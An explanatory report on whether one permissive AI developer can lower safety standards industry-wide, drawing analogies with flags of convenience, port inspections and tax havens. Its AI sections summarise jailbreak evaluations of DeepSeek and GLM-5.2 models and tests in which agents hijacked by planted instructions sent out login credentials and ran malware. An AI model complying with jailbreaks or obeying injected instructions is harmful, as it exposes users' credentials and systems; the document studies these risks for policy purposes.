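# Whether one permissive AI developer can set the safety floor for the whole industry

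## What it means for one developer to set the safety floor

Companies that build large AI models decide what those models will refuse to do. They train models to turn down certain requests, put filters on inputs and outputs, and close the accounts of people who abuse the service. The strength of these safeguards varies widely between developers. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the US standards agency NIST, compared models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with US models. Testers used a common jailbreak, a trick of wording that gets a model to ignore its safety training. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests under this jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models.

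A permissive developer is one whose safeguards are clearly weaker than those of rivals with models of similar capability. Its presence is awkward for everyone else. If a person whom a strict developer turns away can get the same help next door, the strict developer's refusal may protect nobody. The strict firms may then relax their own safeguards, which cost money and annoy customers. Or a government may step in and hold all of them to a higher standard. Whether one firm can set the safety floor for the whole industry depends on which of these happens, and it also depends on what "floor" means, since the word can stand for at least three quantities:

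- The access floor is the weakest safeguard that a person determined to find it can reach anywhere in the market.
- Average exposure is the risk that ordinary users meet, given the products they actually use.
- The common standard is the level of safeguards that most developers in the industry keep.

One lax developer can lower the access floor on the day it launches, even with hardly any customers. Average exposure barely changes until many people use the product. The common standard changes only if other firms change what they do, and they may not.

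The access floor also varies from one danger to the next, as CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) illustrates. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters. It refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, even under a public jailbreak, but refused none of ten tasks that involved building attack code for a known software flaw. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the US ones. CAISI treats these figures as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone running it on their own machines can remove its refusals. GLM-5.2 was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then half a year old, so any floor it set applied to that level of ability and not to the best models on sale at the time.

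### Regulatory arbitrage and the race to the bottom

People looked for the loosest rules long before chatbots existed. A 2019 post on Oxford Law Blogs defines regulatory arbitrage as structuring an activity to take advantage of gaps or differences between laws, and gives tax shelters, shadow banking and companies that move across borders as examples. The idea extends easily to private rules, since someone who picks an AI model because it refuses less is also choosing a supplier for its looser rules. To explain why there is not more arbitrage, the post cites the legal scholar Victor Fleischer's list of constraints: the law itself, the cost of arranging the deal, professional standards, ethics and politics. Most of these probably restrain an established company much more than a person planning a crime.

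In a race to the bottom, suppliers lower their standards in turn, each because the others have done so or may do so, whereas arbitrage is done by customers. The idea grew out of American company law, which lets a business incorporate in one state and operate in another. Justice Louis Brandeis, dissenting in the Supreme Court case Liggett v. Lee (1933), described how New Jersey's permissive statutes drew companies away from New York, and how New York loosened its own law in 1890, 1892 and 1901. "The race was one not of diligence but of laxity," he wrote (text from FindLaw). The law professor William Cary applied the phrase "race to the bottom" to Delaware in 1974. *Delaware as Demon* (Loewenstein, 2000) recounts his argument that Delaware lived off incorporation fees and managers choose where to incorporate, so the state favoured managers at the expense of shareholders. Ralph Winter replied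 in 1977 that the race instead leads to better law. He argued that investors pay less for shares in a company under bad law, so managers who choose such a law face more expensive capital and perhaps a hostile takeover.

Winter's view gained wide support among scholars. *Vigorous Race or Leisurely Walk* (2002) quotes Michael Klausner's 1995 judgement that there was "a broad consensus" that the race was to the top, or at least toward it. Loewenstein doubts both this account and Cary's. Delaware's law had not moved steadily against shareholders in the 25 years after Cary wrote, and most states, on Loewenstein's evidence, hardly compete for incorporations at all. Few had tried to build specialised business courts to rival Delaware's. A lax jurisdiction with many customers is therefore weak evidence of a race, unless there are signs that other jurisdictions are changing their rules to win those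 customers back.

How far Winter's reply applies to AI depends on who bears the harm. Investors can mark down a company governed by bad law because they would bear the loss themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many harms from AI fall on third parties, such as the victims of sexual images made without consent, and that companies may then have too little reason to prevent them. Buyers of a permissive model have no reason to pay less for it because it might harm someone else, and some will pay more. Other safety failures hurt the customer. NIST found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. In the simulated tests, hijacked agents sent out login credentials and ran malware. Businesses have a strong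 reason to avoid a supplier whose agents do this, so competition can raise standards for failures that hurt the customer.

A common standard can also fall because firms are racing each other, even when there is no permissive rival to copy. Firms that spend heavily on reducing risk may fall behind firms that put speed first, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a firm in a hurry may cut its safeguards to release a model sooner. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* (2026) described companies loosening their safeguards in a race to be first.

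### Weakest links and sums

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer classified public goods by how individual contributions combine into a total. The distinction fits the gap between the access floor and average exposure fairly well. Varian explains it in *System Reliability and Free Riding* with the example of a wall around a city. In what he calls the total effort case, the wall's strength depends on the sum of the builders' efforts, so one builder's extra work can make up for another's idleness. In the weakest link case, the wall varies in height and attackers come over at the lowest point, so only the least effort counts.

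Suppose two parties each choose an effort *x*, at a cost of *c* per unit, and each gains *v* if the system holds. The probability *P* that it holds depends on some combination *F* of the two efforts. Party 1's expected payoff is then

P(F(x₁, x₂)) · v₁ − c₁x₁

In the weakest-link case, *F* is the smaller of the two efforts. If party 1 is already doing more than party 2, another unit of effort from party 1 costs c₁ without raising *F*, so party 1 does best by reducing its effort to party 2's level. Party 1 also has a ceiling, the effort at which one more unit would cost as much as the benefit it adds (where v₁P′(x) = c₁), and will not exceed it however hard party 2 works. Many levels of matching effort are stable, including very low ones, and the highest is the ceiling of the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost. In the total-effort case, by contrast, *F* is x₁ + x₂, and the party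 with the highest ratio does all the work while the other free rides.

Varian also finds that when parties differ in how burdensome they find effort, adding more of them makes a system that depends on total effort more reliable, because someone is more likely to find effort easy. A weakest-link system becomes less reliable, because the new parties may include one that finds effort very burdensome. If the parties are all alike, their number makes no difference in the weakest-link case, and they can settle on the level that is best for all of them together. For AI, this suggests that each new developer of a capable model adds another chance of a very low access floor, even if the typical developer is as careful as ever.

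In the model, everyone behind the wall suffers if it falls. But an AI developer may lose very little when a stranger is harmed, so its *v* can be close to zero, which gives it less reason to take care than the people behind the wall have. Varian's remedy for the weakest-link case is a negligence rule, under which a court sets a level of due care and makes any party that falls short of it pay the other's losses. The parties could have matched each other at many levels of care, and the rule also gives them one to settle on.

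### When a laxer rival makes safeguards useless

Protection against deliberate misuse seems to be only as strong as the most permissive model, since a person who wants help with a weapon needs only one model that will give it. Developers therefore increasingly assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open-weight model that merely repeats what people can already get cheaply elsewhere adds minimal risk. It adds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with such a baseline. Some developers use their rivals' models as the baseline, and their safety frameworks (published policies on which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards) contain competitor clauses that let them relax their safeguards if a rival is laxer.

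For misuse, that reasoning holds only under certain conditions. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) set out three such conditions and doubt that any of them holds. They assume throughout that the two models are equally capable.

A lax model can set the safety floor only for misusers who know about it. Many may not, especially if nobody has published what it can do. They may keep using a famous product that refuses their requests, and if that product then drops its safeguards, they get help they would not have found elsewhere.

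They also have to be able to switch suppliers without much expense, effort or loss of quality. Williams and colleagues think this is probably true in most cases. But models differ in how much computing power they need and how hard they are to set up, and moving from a hosted service to an open-weight model can be comparatively expensive.

The third condition, which the authors rate the least likely to hold, is that misusers gain nothing from using two lax models together. Models have different strengths, so someone who can freely use two may get further than with either alone. A strict firm that becomes more permissive can then add to the danger even if every misuser already uses the lax rival's model daily.

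An accident here is harm from a model that behaves in ways nobody intended, such as giving bad medical advice, feeding a user's delusions or helping with a suicide attempt. The people hurt were using whatever product they happened to have, rather than seeking out the one with the weakest safeguards. Williams and colleagues point out that the total harm therefore grows with the number of people exposed. If a large developer copies a small lax one, its own users become less safe, regardless of what the small one was already doing. Williams and colleagues expect the risk of losing control of a model to be even less likely to stay constant as more developers become lax. If one risky model carries a 1% chance of such an event, a second could roughly double the risk, and escaped models might make each other worse.

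### A worked example

Take ten equally capable developers with equal shares of the market. Nine are strict and let through 1% of harmful requests. One is lax and lets through 90%. People with harmful aims start out spread across the ten firms like everyone else, and each makes one request. Some of those who start at strict firms switch to the lax one before asking. Let

- *s* be the lax firm's share of the market,
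- *f* be the fraction of the strict firms' misusers who switch,
- *a* and *b* be the fractions of harmful requests that strict and lax firms let through.

The share of harmful requests that succeed is then

(1 − s)(1 − f)a + [s + (1 − s)f]b

If nobody switches, this gives 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 90% = 9.9%. The table shows how the result changes if more people switch, if the lax firm holds only 2% of the market, or if one of the nine strict firms copies the lax one.

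| Strict firms' misusers who switch | One lax firm, 10% share | One lax firm, 2% share | Two lax firms, 10% share each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 2.78% | 18.8% |
| A third | 36.6% | 31.9% | 42.5% |
| All | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The access floor is the same in every cell because a determined person can always find a firm that lets through 90% of misuse attempts, but the success rate ranges from under 3% to 90%. A permissive firm's small market share limits the harm only if misusers don't switch firms. Once a third of the strict firms' misusers switch, a permissive firm with 2% of the market does nearly as much harm as one with 10%.

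The last column bears on the claim that a strict firm's safeguards have become pointless. If a strict firm with market share *t* copies the lax one, the success rate rises by

t(1 − f)(b − a)

This is zero only if *f* is 1, meaning every misuser has already left. The firm's decision adds 8.9 percentage points if none switch and still adds 5.9 if a third do. Nobody knows *f* precisely. It is higher when switching is easy and lower when misusers don't know about the lax model, so for most kinds of misuse it is presumably between 0 and 1. In that range, a strict firm's safeguards stop fewer people than they would without the lax rival, but they still stop some.

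Small steps can also add up. With no switching, if all nine strict firms copy the lax one, one after another, each adds 8.9 points and the total rises from 9.9% to 90%. Williams and colleagues describe a "boiling frog" version of this, in which each company judges its own contribution small and nobody tracks the sum. They distinguish it from a sudden race to the bottom, in which one defector prompts many firms to cut their safeguards at about the same time.

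The top row usually applies to accidents, since they are unintended and people don't switch suppliers to cause them. For the rarest and worst kinds of misuse, the percentages may understate the lax developer's effect. A plot to release a pathogen needs to succeed only once, and the few people serious enough to attempt it are also the most likely to seek out the lax model. The strict firms' safeguards may do little to stop them, even when the average misuser never switches. The example also assumes that the ten models are equally capable, which is rarely true of real models. In NIST's tests, the best US model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best, so a misuser who switched to DeepSeek would have found a more compliant but less capable assistant.

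## Shipping registries: cheap flags and port inspections

A merchant ship on the high seas sails under the flag of one state, and that state's law applies on board. Under Article 91 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), each state sets its own conditions for granting ships its nationality. Article 94 requires the state to control those ships in administrative, technical and social matters. In practice, the flag state has to enforce the international conventions on safety, pollution, crew training and working conditions. Governments negotiate these conventions at two UN agencies, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) and the International Labour Organization (ILO).

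Closed registries accept only ships whose owners or crews have ties to the country, while open registries also accept foreign-owned ships. UNCLOS calls for a "genuine link" between ship and state, but no binding international framework governs registration, according to IMO's *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters*. A 1986 UN convention would create one, but it needs 40 member states with more than a quarter of the world's tonnage between them to take effect, and only 15 had joined by March 2020.

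Open registries, which critics call "flags of convenience", are a simple form of regulatory arbitrage. A shipowner can change the law that applies on board by filing some papers, and the ship carries on with the same trade. About thirty states run an open registry, mostly for the income, according to Watterson, Osborne and Grant (2020) in *Open registries as an enabler of maritime sanctions evasion*. These states compete for clients with lighter regulation, lower fees and faster certification. Owners also left their home flags because of crewing rules. The International Chamber of Shipping's *Request for Comments Concerning Order of Investigation* (2025), a submission from the shipowners' trade association to a US inquiry, attributes the rapid growth of open registries in the 1980s to rich countries' limits on hiring seafarers who lived abroad.

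About 4% of the world's merchant fleet sailed under open-registry flags in the 1950s and more than 30% by the mid-1980s, according to Gianni's *Real and Present Danger*, a 2008 report for the transport unions and the conservation group WWF. Gianni also cites UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, which put the ten largest open registries at 53.7% of world tonnage in 2007. The top ten now hold 55%, according to ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*. The two top-ten lists may differ, but most of the shift seems to have happened before 2007.

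Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands had the largest registers at the start of 2026, according to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026). The Maritime Executive's *Big Three* (2026) gives their shares of tonnage in 2025 as 17.4%, 15.2% and 12.5%, or 45.1% together. Their ships tend to be large, so the three flags cover only 16.2% of the world's vessels by number, according to UNCTAD data reproduced in WorldPorts' *UNCTAD*.

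### Inspection in port

A ship in a foreign port is also subject to that country's law, whatever flag it flies. European governments began to use this power together after March 1978, when the Liberian-flagged tanker Amoco Cadiz ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of crude oil. Several of them had only just agreed to check working conditions on foreign ships, and public anger pushed them to check safety and pollution as well. This led to the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on port state control, which was signed on 26 January 1982, according to the Council of the European Union. Paris MoU (2018) gives the number of original signatories as 14. The agreement now has 28 members in Europe and Canada, including Russia, which the others suspended in May 2022.

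Inspectors board a foreign ship and check whether it and its crew meet the international conventions. They record any deficiencies, detain the ship if these are serious, and can ban it from the region's ports if it keeps failing. Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 16,474 inspections in 2025. Inspectors found deficiencies in 9,879 of them, detained ships 688 times and issued 19 bans.

Port inspection is a market-access rule, since it applies wherever a ship docks, whatever the rules of its home registry. Nearly all the standards already existed, and the large open registries had signed up to them, but the registries could still compete on how strictly they enforced them. Port inspection helps make up for weak enforcement and produces a public record of how well each flag enforces the standards.

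The record takes the form of a white, a grey and a black list. The Paris members set a yardstick, *p*, of 7% of inspections ending in detention. For a flag whose ships have had *N* inspections in the past three years, two limits follow:

black-to-grey limit = Np + 0.5 + z√(Np(1 − p))

grey-to-white limit = Np − 0.5 − z√(Np(1 − p))

Here *z* is 1.645, for 95% certainty. The square root term allows for chance, so that one bad month does not put a small registry on the black list. A flag goes on the black list if it has more detentions than the upper limit, and on the white list if it has fewer than the lower limit. Liberia had 6,319 inspections between 2023 and 2025, which gives an upper limit of 476 and a lower limit of 408. Its ships had 276 detentions, so it is on the white list. Flags with fewer than 30 inspections in the three years are not put on any list.

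| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Netherlands | 2,610 | 46 | 1.8% | White |
| Malta | 3,637 | 101 | 2.8% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Saint Kitts and Nevis | 372 | 42 | 11.3% | Black |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
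| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

The ten black-listed flags together account for about 5% of the inspections in those years and about a fifth of the detentions.

### How a flag changes a ship's chance of inspection

Ships under a flag with a poor record lose more time to inspections, because the Paris members use that record to decide how often to inspect them. The Danish Maritime Authority's *Ship risk profile* sets out the points system. A tanker, bulk carrier or passenger ship gets 2 points for its type, and any ship over 12 years old gets 1. A black-listed flag adds 1 point if it is rated "medium risk" and 2 if its rating is worse. Poor performance by the operating company adds 2 points. Poor performance by the organisation that certifies the ship adds 1, as do two or more detentions in the past three years. A ship that reaches 5 points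 is classed as high-risk.

A ship qualifies as low risk only if its flag is on the white list and has been through an IMO audit. Its operator and certifying organisation must also have high ratings, and it must have had no more than five deficiencies in any recent inspection. Its age and type don't affect whether it qualifies. All other ships are standard risk.

A 15-year-old oil tanker with a good operator, a good certifier and a clean record starts with 3 points. The table uses the intervals in Paris MoU's *Selection scheme* to show what happens if the owner changes only the flag.

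| Flag | Points | Risk class | Months between inspections | Inspections in three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panama (white) | 3 | Low | 24–36 | 1 or 2 |
| Sierra Leone (grey) | 3 | Standard | 10–12 | 3 or 4 |
| Togo (black, medium risk) | 4 | Standard | 10–12 | 3 or 4 |
| Comoros (black, very high risk) | 5 | High | 5–6 | 6 or 7 |

Switching the ship's flag from Panama to the Comoros would at least triple its routine inspections. The flag matters less for other ships. A new container ship under the Comorian flag has only 2 points and remains standard risk.

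More inspections make a detention more likely, and the delay alone costs the owner money. According to the International Chamber of Shipping, inspection results are public, customers study them before hiring a ship, and a flag's record can affect insurance premiums. After repeated detentions, a ship can lose access to the region. According to the European Parliament, EU rules require member states to turn away any ship that flies a low-performing flag and has been detained more than twice in 36 months. Inspenet's *MV "OLGA S" loses access to Paris MoU ports after third detention* reports that one such ship, registered in Saint Kitts and Nevis, was banned for three months.

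Customers and insurers have the influence here that investors have in Winter's account of company law. The victims of an oil spill mostly have no such influence over the shipowner, but port inspections turn some of the harm into a cost for the owner, who then has a reason to prefer a better flag. This also puts pressure on registries. The Faroese Maritime Authority's *Faroe Islands remain on the Paris MoU White list* (2026) reports that the registry, which had had eight detentions in three years, responded to a fall from 30th to 37th on the white list with more inspections of its own ships.

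### Whether safety standards rose

Two of Europe's worst tanker disasters after the Amoco Cadiz involved ships from open registries. Allen, in *Revisiting the Thames Formula*, describes the Erika, a 24-year-old Maltese-flagged ship that broke up off France in 1999, and the Prestige, a 26-year-old Bahamian-flagged ship that broke in two off Spain in 2002. Both flags are now well inside the white list, with detention rates under 3%. Allen also quotes a UN consultative group's 2004 finding that casualty rates had "plummeted". Two years later, a different UN-chartered group still saw an "urgent" need for states to enforce the rules better.

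The International Chamber of Shipping, a shipowners' association, describes the large open registries as among the best performers in the world and says the situation has changed greatly since the 1990s (*When assessing the quality of a flag State's performance*, 2026). The claim rests on the association's annual table, which marks each flag on 19 criteria such as port inspection results and ratification of conventions. In the latest edition, the Bahamas, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and Panama each had at most one negative mark, as did China, Greece and Japan, according to MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026).

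A table in which all of the largest flags pass can identify a very bad registry, but it hardly separates a good one from an average one, and a country can ratify a convention without enforcing it. The white list has a similar weakness. Its benchmark is a 7% detention rate, but only about 4% of inspections in the region end in detention, so a flag can be worse than average and still be white. With a 4% benchmark, the formula would put Panama on the black list and Liberia on the grey one. The Marshall Islands, Malta, the Bahamas and Singapore would all stay white, while the United Kingdom would narrowly drop to grey. Some large open registries therefore match or beat traditional flags, but the two largest are mediocre.

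Detention rates are a rough measure of safety. Inspectors visit risky ships more often, so a few bad ships greatly raise a small registry's rate. Rates also vary by ship type. In 2025, 6.8% of inspections of general cargo ships ended in detention, compared with 2.0% for container ships. A flag popular with owners of old cargo ships will look worse than one that attracts container lines, even if the two enforce the rules equally well. A single accident is an even weaker measure. The Dali, which brought down a bridge in Baltimore in 2024, was registered in Singapore, and inspectors detain Singapore's ships less often than Germany's.

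Older research was harsher on open registries. Watterson and colleagues cite studies that link them to poor records on pollution, illegal fishing and the safety of ships and crews, including a comparison of ship losses by flag over 20 years. Much of this work predates the improvement that shipowners describe, and the studies on ship safety date from 1999 to 2014. In *Flagging Standards* (2006), the political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre argued that the threat of exclusion from ports and other benefits had led many open registries to raise their standards, though only to a middling level.

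It is hard to tell how much of the credit belongs to port inspections. The shipowners' association also mentions IMO audits of flag states, a code that requires shipping companies to run safety management systems, and stricter rules on crew qualifications, all of which arrived during the same decades. The recent trend is less encouraging. The share of Paris MoU inspections that ended in detention rose from 2.99% in 2019 to 4.18% in 2025, and Paris MoU found no single type of deficiency that explained the rise.

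### Crews and wages

Competition did weaken one common standard, the limits on hiring foreign crews. Many owners had left their home flags to escape these limits, and the older registries then loosened them. The International Chamber of Shipping writes that rich countries, with the "notable exception" of the United States, have largely removed them. Denmark, France, Germany and Norway have also opened second, "international" registers that work much like open ones. This comes closer to a race to the bottom than anything in the safety record, because jurisdictions moved their rules toward those of laxer rivals. Some sailors gained from the change, though, because a rule that reserves jobs for Norwegians protects them by shutting out others, such as Filipinos.

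The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), a global body of unions, has campaigned against flags of convenience since 1948. It applies the term to any ship whose real owner is in a different country from its flag, and its list of such flags includes the French and German international registers. The ITF believes these flags attract "unscrupulous shipowners and operators", as a union official put it in MarineLink's *ITF Backs US Investigation into Flags of Convenience, Calls for Industry-Wide Accountability* (2025).

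Shipowners reply that crews from developing countries generally earn more on these ships than under their own national flags. The association says ordinary sailors on ships registered in India or Bangladesh often earn only the ILO minimum, while many owners under open flags sign ITF wage agreements well above it. It says many of them sign because dockworkers in ITF unions might otherwise boycott their ships. So the higher wages also depend on pressure in the ports, from unions instead of inspectors. The comparison leaves out the wages that owners used to pay under European or American flags, which are presumably the ones the unions have in mind.

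In late 2024 the Paris inspectors ran a special campaign on wages and employment contracts. They checked 3,863 ships and detained 30 (0.78%) for serious failings in these areas. The low rate suggests that sailors generally get the pay and terms they were promised, but it is little evidence of how good those terms are.

Conditions are much worse under fringe registries. *Why governments are turning up the heat on flag states*, an editorial in Lloyd's List, names Tanzania, Cameroon, the Comoros, Palau, and Saint Kitts and Nevis as the five flags with the worst records of abandoned crews. Lloyd's List is a trade paper that has long supported open registries. All five flags are on the Paris black list. Four have signed the Maritime Labour Convention, which requires a flag state to make sure there is money for abandoned sailors' wages, food and journey home.

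### Tankers that avoid the inspectors

Port inspections work on ships that need to enter well-run ports. Since 2022, Western sanctions on Russian oil have expanded a fleet of tankers that mostly don't need to. Lloyd's List counts a tanker as part of this "dark fleet" if it is at least 15 years old, hides its real owner, works only in sanctioned oil trades and uses deceptive shipping practices. Many of these ships also change flags repeatedly. Not all of them are breaking the law. The shipowners' association points out that only UN sanctions bind every country, so a ship from a country outside the Western sanctions may carry Russian oil if it meets the usual safety and insurance rules.

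Open registries were already helping sanctions evaders before the war in Ukraine. Watterson and colleagues examined the ships on the US sanctions list of September 2019, excluding Iranian-flagged ones because the US sanctions those automatically. Of the remaining ships, 88% flew the flag of an open registry when the US listed them. By comparison, Watterson and colleagues put open registries' share of world tonnage at upwards of 70%. Open registries tend to have large ships, so their share of vessels by number is probably smaller, which would make their overrepresentation on the list greater.

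Money is reportedly the main reason some registries don't check their customers closely. Checking who really owns a ship and where it sails takes staff and software, and anonymity is part of what some registries sell. Some states also let a private company run the registry, and the company pays them for the use of the flag. In 2016 Tanzania registered nearly 50 ships with links to North Korea, some of them already under US sanctions. Panama registered another in 2017, although public databases gave its owner's address as Pyongyang. Panama is on the white list, which suggests that a registry can improve its ships' safety without checking its customers much more closely. Port inspectors look mainly at the condition of the ship and the treatment of its crew, so they put little pressure on registries to find out who their customers are.

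Ships in the sanctions trade can avoid even the safety checks. The Paris MoU warns that some possibly substandard ships now pass through its members' coastal waters without calling at a port, so they escape inspection. A tanker carrying oil from a Russian Baltic port to Asia can do this, and it then adds no detentions to its flag's record in the region, whatever its condition. In 2025, Paris MoU members carried out only two inspections of ships flagged in Gabon and eight of ships flagged in the Gambia, and none led to a detention. A flag with too few inspections to be listed adds no points to a ship's risk score, though the ship can't be classed as low-risk.

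Some ships go further and fly a flag that no state has given them. IMO describes several methods. A ship may keep using a flag after its registration has ended. Fraudsters set up convincing websites and pose as a country's official registry, or send forged papers to IMO to obtain ship identification numbers. Crews also broadcast false identities over the tracking system that ships use to avoid collisions. The Democratic Republic of the Congo first raised the problem at IMO in 2017, when it reported that about 73 ships were using its flag fraudulently. Cases involving seven other countries followed, including Fiji, Samoa and Vanuatu. IMO gives no current total, but Paris MoU lists the rise of false flags among the problems that most need a global response.

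IMO has responded with a database of genuine registries and a "false flag" mark on the public records of ships that a country has disowned. In March 2025 its legal committee also began work on guidelines for registering ships, due in 2027. The guidelines will not be binding, according to UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025). They may help an honest registry with poor controls, but they will do less about a fake registry or a country that makes money by registering ships without checking them.

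The United States has been considering penalties. The Federal Maritime Commission's *Investigation Into Flags of Convenience and Unfavorable Conditions* (2025) opened an inquiry in May 2025 into whether other countries' flagging rules harm US trade. The commission spoke of a "race to the bottom", according to gCaptain's *U.S. FMC Launches Investigation into Flags of Convenience Amid Growing Safety Concerns*. It can charge ships that want to visit American ports up to $1 million a voyage, limit their port calls and ban certain cargoes, according to Tono's *Flags of Convenience Part Two*. It had received about 40 comments by the August deadline, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *US Federal Maritime Commission flags of convenience investigation advances* (2025).

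The inquiry does not appear to have produced findings or penalties so far. MarineLink's *FMC Proposes Remedies to Counteract Unfavorable Spanish Shipping Conditions* (2026) reports that a separate inquiry, into Spain's refusal to admit certain US-flagged ships, took from December 2024 to October 2026 to reach a proposed fee of $200,000 a voyage on Spanish-flagged ships. Meanwhile, the commission has defended Panama's registry, the second-largest open registry. Its new chairman, Laura DiBella, accused China of running a campaign of inspections against Panamanian ships, according to The Maritime Executive's *FMC Chair Concerned China is Weaponizing Inspections of Panama-Flag Ships*. Governments can use port inspections to put pressure on a rival as well as to make ships safer, and a detention for political reasons is not evidence about the flag's safety standards.

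Even a large American fee would have little effect on a tanker that never visits the United States. For an owner who needs European ports, the worst flag that still makes commercial sense is probably much stricter than it was in 1978. For everyone else, the access floor is very low, since a tanker sailing between Russia and a willing buyer can fly a flag that no state has granted it. This is risky because a ship without a nationality has no state to protect it, and UNCLOS lets foreign warships board it on the high seas. But boarding ships one at a time at sea is much harder than inspecting them when they come into port.

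## Offshore finance: bank secrecy, tax rates and countries that stay out

A shipowner who wants looser rules can register the ship under another country's flag. Similarly, people and companies who want to pay less tax can move their money abroad, and small jurisdictions compete for it by offering either secrecy or low tax rates.

Bank secrecy attracts private wealth. Most rich countries tax their residents on income from anywhere in the world, so a French saver owes French tax on interest earned in Zurich. French banks report interest to the tax authority automatically, which makes it almost impossible to hide. Swiss banks traditionally reported nothing, so France had to rely on the saver to declare the interest. Swiss law therefore limited how well France could enforce taxes on its own residents.

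Low tax rates attract company profits, mostly legally and in the open. A multinational can place its patents in a low-tax country and charge its other subsidiaries for using them, which moves the profits there while the staff and customers stay where they were. A large country must then either accept losing some of its tax base or cut its own rate. A haven can keep its rate low because even a 3% tax on profits from other countries can raise a lot of money for a small population.

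### The treaties of 2009

Until the financial crisis, most tax havens refused to share bank information. In April 2009 the G20, a group of large economies, demanded that each haven sign at least 12 treaties to exchange this information and threatened sanctions against any that refused. All of them agreed within five days. By the end of the year they had signed more than 300 treaties, and the G20 had declared the era of bank secrecy over. *The End of Bank Secrecy* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) examined where the money held in these havens went.

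The treaties had two weaknesses. First, a government could request information only about a specific taxpayer it already had good reason to suspect. The United States had more than 80 tax treaties but made only 894 requests between 2006 and 2010, although one Swiss bank had admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. Second, the treaties left many havens and countries unconnected. Linking every haven with every country would have taken around 11,000 treaties, and almost a third of those that havens signed in 2009 were with other havens, which did nothing to help other countries collect tax.

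One French case shows how people could keep money hidden by moving it to countries that stayed out. After France and Switzerland agreed to exchange information, secret recordings captured one of France's richest people and her wealth manager discussing two undeclared Swiss accounts worth $160 million. The manager suggested moving the money to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had promised to share information with France. The money went back to France only after the recordings became public.

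To find out how common such moves were, Johannesen and Zucman used restricted data from the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. The data show how much the residents of each country held in banks in 13 havens, including Switzerland, Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, in each quarter from late 2003 to mid-2011. They estimated this equation:

log(Depositsᵢⱼq) = α + β · Signedᵢⱼq + γᵢⱼ + θq + εᵢⱼq

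*Deposits* is the amount that residents of country *i* hold in haven *j* in quarter *q*. *Signed* is 1 if the two can exchange information in that quarter and 0 otherwise. The term γ controls for lasting features of each pair of countries, such as distance or a common language, and θ controls for shocks that affect all pairs at once, such as the financial crisis. β then measures how deposits changed after a treaty, compared with deposits between pairs that had none.

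A treaty reduced deposits by about 11%. Some of these deposits belonged to companies that the treaties did not affect. If tax evaders owned half of all the deposits, as Johannesen and Zucman assume, their deposits fell by about 22%. The treaties had no effect on deposits that banks held with each other, which play no part in personal tax evasion, so it is unlikely that the cooperative havens were losing business for some other reason.

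Most of the money that moved went to other havens, and total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011. Each extra treaty that a country signed raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2% in every haven that still had no treaty with it, but not in havens that had one. The rise was 1.8% in havens that also stayed outside the Savings Directive, an EU scheme for taxing the interest that EU residents earned abroad. Deposits grew by 60% in Cyprus, which signed only two treaties that met the international standard, and fell by 15% in Guernsey, which signed 19. A haven therefore had good reason to sign the required 12 treaties and then stop.

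Some evaders could have left their money where it was and started declaring it. Swiss data can be used to check this because they record the share of interest that EU residents chose to declare. That share rose between 2006 and 2011, but no faster for countries that had signed a treaty with Switzerland, and it was still only 10–20%.

The study is a rare measurement of how many customers leave when a supplier becomes stricter, which is the fraction *f* in the worked example about AI developers. On Johannesen and Zucman's assumption, only about a fifth of the evaders' money moved, even though moving a deposit is fairly easy. But the treaties led to so few requests that many evaders may have seen no need to move, so their willingness to switch could be much higher. Evaders who hid behind shell companies seem to have reacted more strongly. Johannesen and Zucman can't see who owned those accounts,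 but under plausible assumptions a treaty cut such deposits by 45%. The evaders who hid most carefully were also the readiest to leave, and the same is probably true of people who want an AI model for something seriously harmful.

### Automatic reporting

The United States had meanwhile put pressure on the banks themselves through the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which Congress passed in 2010. The law requires foreign financial institutions to report their American customers' accounts to the US tax authority. An institution that refuses faces a 30% withholding tax on certain payments from the United States. Few international banks can do without those payments, so a haven gains little by staying out. FATCA works as a market-access rule, much like port inspections for ships.

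Almost all financial institutions agreed to report to the US tax authority under FATCA, according to Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2026), in *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*. The first reports arrived in 2015, and the wealth in havens reported under FATCA amounts to 9.4% of American GDP. Some of the owners may have been declaring their accounts all along, so not all of this wealth was necessarily hidden before.

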